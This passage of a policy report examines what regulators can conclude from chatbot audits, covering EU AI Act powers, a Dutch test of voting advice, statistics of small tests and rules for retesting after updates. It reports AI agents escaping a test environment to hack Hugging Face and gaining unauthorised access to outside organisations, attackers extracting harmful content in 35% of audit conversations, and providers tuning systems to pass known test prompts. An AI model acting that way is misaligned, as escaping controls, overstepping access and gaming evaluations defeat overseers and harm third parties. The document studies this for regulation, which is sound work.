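Companies' terms of service can also be an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they examined had terms that restrict benchmarking, or that ban some competing uses in ways that may discourage outside testing. A team should read the terms before starting an audit, and get legal advice if they seem to forbid publishing the results.

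Readers most need the individual scores when the expert raters disagreed, because the headline figure then depends heavily on how the team settled the disputes. Low agreement is therefore not a good reason to leave those scores out.

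## What regulators can conclude from a one-time audit

A one-time audit shows how a chatbot answered certain questions on certain days. If it finds dangerous or misleading answers, a regulator deciding whether to act usually also needs to know whether the company broke a legal duty, how many people received such answers, and whether the problem continues.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health. An audit finding that half of a chatbot's nutrition answers are problematic would not in itself show a breach of either duty.

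The evidence needed also depends on the decision. A regulator can easily correct a mistaken warning, but a mistaken fine or certificate does more damage. Each law sets its own standard, so this table is only a rough guide:

| Decision | What the regulator needs to show | What a one-time audit can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | The failure happens and could harm people who rely on the product now | Often enough, if the audit is recent |
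| Request for information | A sensible reason for asking | Enough, even if the audit is small |
| Formal investigation | A plausible breach of a particular duty, unlikely to be chance | Enough if a second test confirms it |
| Order to change the product | The current product breaches the duty, and there is a way to check the remedy | Only a starting point, because the current version needs its own test |
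| Fine | A past breach, how long it lasted, how serious it was and often who was at fault | A lead to follow up in the company's records |
| Certificate of compliance | The product meets a standard and will go on meeting it | Very little beyond the dates and version tested |

### Requests, orders and fines

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Act also lets the Commission request documents and information, and evaluate a model if the replies are insufficient.

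These powers were first tested on incidents involving AI agents rather than chatbot answers. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. It then asked both companies for information on matters including security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies, and that formal investigations could open that month.

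Even without a precise failure rate, a regulator could respond to a chatbot audit by asking the company which versions the app used on the test dates, what has changed since, and what the company's own tests found.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in the agent cases. One question is whether it covers models that escape a testing environment (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). That question doesn't arise for a public chatbot, which is already on the market. But the powers in force since August concern models, and an audit of an app tests the model together with its filters, hidden instructions and search. The AI Office would need the company's records or an evaluation of its own to attribute a failure to the model.

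Steel and colleagues, who designed their audit around Canada's proposed Bill C-34, couldn't separate the effect of ChatGPT's safeguards from that of its model. A regulator wouldn't need to separate them under the bill, because it would place duties directly on consumer chatbot services, and the company chooses both the model and the safeguards.

Before ordering a company to change its product, a regulator needs a way to check compliance. This is easiest when the breach is a fixed feature of the product. The Dutch data protection authority's *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) describes a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA gives users of very large platforms the right to a feed that isn't based on profiling. A Dutch judge found that Meta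 had made this option too hard to find and that its apps kept switching users back to the profiled feed.

The judge gave Meta two weeks to comply, with penalties of up to €5 million, and Meta later won an extension to 31 December 2025. Anyone with a phone could have checked both faults and could also check the remedy. Dutch regulators had no power to act, because Meta is based in Ireland and the Irish regulator and the Commission supervise it. Bits of Freedom could still go to a national court, and a team with audit evidence might be able to do the same if the audited chatbot falls under the DSA.

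Chatbot answers vary, so a regulator's order about them needs a pass mark. Suppose a regulator orders a company to stop its chatbot from recommending political parties. Chatbots that at first refused to give NPR's reporters a recommendation gave one after two or three prompts, so the order should cover more than first answers. It could require that the chatbot recommend a party in no more than two of 200 test conversations, each up to five turns long. The company could then choose whether to change the model, the hidden instructions or a filter.

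An outside audit usually can't provide the evidence needed for a fine. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach, and the amount has to reflect the breach's nature, gravity and duration. An audit on a single day doesn't show when a failure began or whether anyone at the company knew about it.

### The Dutch test of voting advice

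Regulators can also run audits themselves. The Dutch data protection authority did so before the general election of 29 October 2025, using statements from Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voting aids. Both ask users roughly 30 questions and show which parties' positions are closest to their answers.

The authority used the statements to build voter profiles that matched the positions of particular parties. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reported that the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat 200 profiles for each party in parliament. It asked each chatbot for the three best-matching parties and compared them with the party the profile was built to match.

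Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports as its main result that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as about 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

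This design avoids several problems of expert audits. Each profile had an expected answer, so nobody had to judge the quality of the advice, and there were enough profiles that the main result is unlikely to be due to chance. The expected answers also provide a baseline for accurate advice. If the test covered all 15 parties elected in 2023, with the same number of profiles for each, a perfect adviser would have put one of the two favoured parties first in only 2 of 15 cases, or 13%.

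The 56% figure doesn't estimate how often chatbots named one of these two parties first to actual voters, because voters aren't spread evenly across parties. The two parties won 62 of the 150 seats in 2023. If chatbot users had been divided in the same proportions, accurate advice would have named one of the two first about 41% of the time. The chatbots' failure to recommend the CDA to profiles that matched it is therefore stronger evidence of distortion than the 56%.

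Real voters may also ask vaguer questions than those asked using the profiles, and not all voters ask chatbots for advice. In a survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18–34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35–54 and 5.9% of older people. People don't always do what they say they will, but these figures suggest that the problem could affect a substantial number of voters.

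That was good evidence for a warning. About a week before the election, the authority advised people not to use chatbots to choose a party and called on the companies to prevent such use. It could do this without knowing which dated versions it had tested or why they favoured two parties, because the test was recent, the election was near, and voters had other tools available.

The authority also argued that systems giving voting advice should meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy and consistency. A company might object that the Act's high-risk list covers systems *intended* to influence voting, and that a general chatbot has no such purpose. The requirements also don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

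In February 2026, the authority reported that companies had said they were taking measures against voting advice, but that these measures often didn't work. It repeated its warning for the municipal elections in March. *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen* (Heerma, 2026), a letter from the Dutch interior minister to parliament, says that the ministry had talked with Anthropic and OpenAI about the companies' responsibilities and would stay in contact.

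The same letter describes a more formal request. In December 2025, the Dutch consumer and market authority asked large platforms and search engines for internal evaluations of the October election and for versions they could publish. All replied, although some said they hadn't finished.

*The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the email and cloud storage company Beeble, describes a second test by the data protection authority before the municipal elections. Less than 1% of the advice from five chatbots named a local party. If this second-hand figure is right, it was a good reason for another warning, but it doesn't show whether the distortion found in October had shrunk. Repeating some of the October questions would have helped answer that.

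### "We have since updated the product"

Companies often reply to an audit by saying that the product has changed since the test. Anthropic said something similar after NPR's test of candidate recommendations. Such a change is relevant to present risk, but it doesn't show that nobody received bad answers before the update. A correction to voting advice in November 2025 would have come too late for anyone who followed the old advice in October.

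An update may not improve a chatbot in every respect, as the study of questions about short stature showed. A regulator should therefore ask for test results from both the old and new versions on questions that the original auditors didn't publish.

The company holds most of the evidence about past exposure as well. A regulator could ask it to:

- stop deleting relevant logs and keep the old version available
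- list every change to the model, hidden instructions, filters, search and routing since the audit
- provide a random sample of past conversations on the subject, with identifying details removed
- run the old and new versions on a set of questions chosen by the regulator

Suppose the company's logs from before the update contain 200,000 conversations a week about a medical condition. Experts read a random 400 of them and find dangerous advice in 24, or 6%. That suggests about 12,000 such conversations a week, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7,000 to 17,000. This is much better evidence of exposure than any outside audit can provide, because the questions come from real users. A rate near zero in a similar sample from after the update would support the company's reply.

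The records may be incomplete. Companies delete some conversations for privacy reasons, and an old version of a chatbot can't recreate an answer exactly if nobody saved the web pages it used. Health conversations are sensitive even without names, so independent experts might have to read them on the company's premises. These are good reasons to ask the company early to preserve its records. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading reply.

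A regulator should still give credit for a quick repair. If every update counted as an admission of guilt, companies might hesitate to fix problems. A good fix could reduce a penalty or make an order unnecessary without changing what the regulator concludes about the earlier period.

Regulators may need a company's records to identify which version of a chatbot caused a problem. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis report that the European Commission opened proceedings under the DSA and that a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. But it remained unclear which version of Grok had produced the images and which version later fixed the problem.

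If an image can be traced to a particular request, the evidence that Grok made it is just as strong when the version is unknown. But the regulator also needs to know when the failure began, whether a change to the model or a filter caused it, and whether xAI tested that change before release. Without these facts, the regulator can't reliably judge how long the breach lasted or how much xAI was at fault, or be confident that the fix addressed the cause.

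Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps with a new audit, because producing such images can be a crime. Steel and colleagues left child sexual abuse material out of their tests because of its legal status. Grok is built into the social network X, so the Commission can use its DSA powers over very large platforms, which include ordering a company to keep relevant documents.

### When a small test finds mostly noise

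Companies have reason to worry that regulators will punish them for chance results. Suppose a regulator puts 20 questions to each of nine chatbots and investigates any that gives three or more dangerous answers. Suppose also that every chatbot has a true failure rate of 5%, which the regulator considers acceptable. Each has a 7.5% chance of reaching three dangerous answers by bad luck, so there is about a 51% chance that at least one company will face an investigation. If the regulator repeats the test every quarter, the chance of at least one investigation over a year is 94%.

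The same test also misses many bad chatbots. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 15% would give fewer than three dangerous answers in 40% of audits. Its maker could then advertise that the chatbot had passed the regulator's test.

A second test solves the first problem. Suppose the regulator asks each flagged chatbot 200 new questions and continues only if at least 20 answers are dangerous. A chatbot that answers dangerously 5% of the time has only about a 0.3% chance of being flagged again, while one that does so 15% of the time has about a 98% chance. The regulator can send an information request after the first test and wait until after the second to open a formal investigation. The second test doesn't catch bad chatbots that the first one missed. To catch more of those, the regulator needs to ask more questions in the first test.

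Even a large sample of provocative questions doesn't represent ordinary use. Their value as evidence depends on the legal duty. If the law bans an output outright, one verified example can be important evidence, even if the tester worked hard to get it. If the law requires reasonable precautions, the regulator also has to consider how much effort it took to produce the failure and who was likely to make that effort.

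In the audit by Steel and colleagues, 145 of 420 conversations with a determined attacker, or 35%, ended with the harmful content. That rate doesn't apply to chatbot users in general. But Claude resisted nearly all of the same attacks, which suggests stronger protection was technically possible. The audit didn't measure how often the resistant systems refused harmless requests, so a regulator would need to check that before making Claude's rate the standard for all chatbots.

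A regulator should also send the company the questions, answers and ratings before it makes a finding. The company might point out an outdated answer key or a fault in the testing software. The regulator should keep other questions in reserve for later tests.

### When a change should lead to a new test

Since chatbots change often, regulators need a rule for when an old audit result is no longer good enough. In the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines include a rough threshold based on the computing power used to modify the model. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this guidance mainly concerns further training and doesn't address many changes to the system around the model.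 For example, a company can rewrite a chatbot's hidden instructions without using any training compute.

California's SB 53 also uses the idea, requiring companies to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to their AI systems, according to Ristea and Mavroudis. The law targets catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, such as help with making biological weapons, so it would almost certainly not cover a change that only made nutrition advice worse.

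Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these vague terms with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
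| Component | A change to hidden instructions, filters, search, routing, tools or computing limits | Log and disclose it within a fixed period |

The component trigger would probably help auditors most. With a one-week deadline, for example, OpenAI would have had to disclose its January 2026 cuts to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time more than two weeks earlier than it did. But companies may change filters and routing very often, and hundreds of notices a month would make the important ones hard to find. A searchable log, with a short notice for changes that affected results on the company's own tests, would be more useful than a notice for every change.

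The drift trigger may be too weak. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model excessively agreeable without obviously giving it a new ability. If its benchmark scores and refusals had stayed about the same, only the drift trigger would have applied, which would have required OpenAI to update its documentation but not retest the model. A large shift in answers about health or self-harm should lead to at least a small expert audit.

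The proposal also leaves open how large a change must be to require a new test, and companies could exploit any fixed threshold. Suppose a new test is required whenever an update lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests by 5 percentage points. Four updates that each lower it by 3 points would not require one, even though the rate falls by 12 points in total. Regulators can prevent this by comparing every update with the last fully evaluated version.

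Abraham and Bucknall also acknowledge that companies may make sure their systems behave well on the reference prompts while other answers drift. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a deliberate form of this, in which a provider tunes a changed system to give its old answers to the prompts that outsiders are likely to use. Rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders keep some secret makes this harder, though Abraham and Bucknall don't expect it to eliminate the problem.

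### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes another approach with AI in medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

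For example, a company that sells software for finding strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could allow each update only if the software still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed test set. A change that let the software look for tumours would be outside the plan and need a new review. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them and had them assessed at the start.

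An approved plan for testing updates would make a certificate of compliance more meaningful for chatbots. Even if an audit found no dangerous advice in 300 randomly chosen answers about voting, the next update could make that result obsolete. Under the plan, the company would repeat an agreed test before each update, and an independent body would hold some of the questions. The company would lose the certificate if it released an update that failed.

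The comparison has limits because the FDA reviews a device for a stated purpose, while people use a general chatbot for almost anything, so no test set could cover all of its uses. A plan might work for a narrow service, such as voting information or advice on how urgently someone needs care. Even then, a new election rule or a misleading web page could make the answers worse without any update by the company, so the plan would also need regular tests between updates.

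### Legal protection for outside testers

Regulators rely partly on evidence from outsiders, but AI companies' terms may discourage people from collecting it. Of the six companies whose terms Abraham and Bucknall flagged as a possible deterrent, only Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which could plausibly cover some tests.

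The risk to doctors or journalists who run audits is hard to judge because Abraham and Bucknall's example of enforcement is a dispute between competitors. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude's API in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. That isn't evidence that companies punish independent audits, but a small team without a lawyer may not want to take the risk.

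Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, or legal protection, for people who test systems in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set period. Notice should come after testers have collected the answers, because a company told beforehand could prepare for the audit. A strict ban on commercial aims could exclude newspapers and NewsGuard, even though they publish findings of public interest. It would be better to require testers to publish their results and not use them to build a rival model.

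The protection should also stop companies from closing testers' accounts in retaliation, since a team can't repeat an audit without access. It shouldn't automatically allow tests that would produce illegal material. A regulator could authorise named testers to run those tests under strict conditions, or require the company to run them under supervision.

### Repeating audits or monitoring all the time

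A regulator can repeat the audit on a schedule or watch continuously for changes. The main cost of repeating it is the experts' time, about 83 hours for two ratings of 250 answers from five chatbots. The table compares three plans, assuming that each chatbot changes noticeably every two months, about as often as the release behind DeepSeek's alias did:

| Plan | Hours a year | Longest wait before testing a changed chatbot |
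|---|---|---|
| Full audit every quarter | 333 | About 13 weeks |
| Full audit every month | 1,000 | About a month |
| Probes every working day, and a new audit of any chatbot that changes | About 700 | A few days, if the probes detect the change |

The last figure includes 500 hours of expert rating and about 200 hours for sending probes by hand, at ten minutes a day for each chatbot. It would rise if the chatbots changed more often or the probes gave many false alarms.

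A quarterly audit would probably miss short-lived problems. A one-day audit every 13 weeks would have had about a 4% chance of falling within the four days of the GPT-4o update. Daily probes would have been much more likely to detect a change, but experts would still have had to read new answers to find out whether users were at risk. Probes also miss harmful behaviour present from the start, so a regulator that uses them should still schedule at least one full audit a year.

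Some audits are much cheaper to repeat than others. The Dutch voting test compares each chatbot's choice with a known party, so a computer can score it. Once the authority has updated the party positions, it could run the test every week before an election at little cost. Audits of medical advice usually need expert raters, so a regulator might reserve frequent audits for questions where a wrong answer could quickly cause serious harm.

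The companies could also pay for the work. The DSA already requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, so for chatbots it would be better to charge the companies a fee and let the regulator choose the auditors and the questions.
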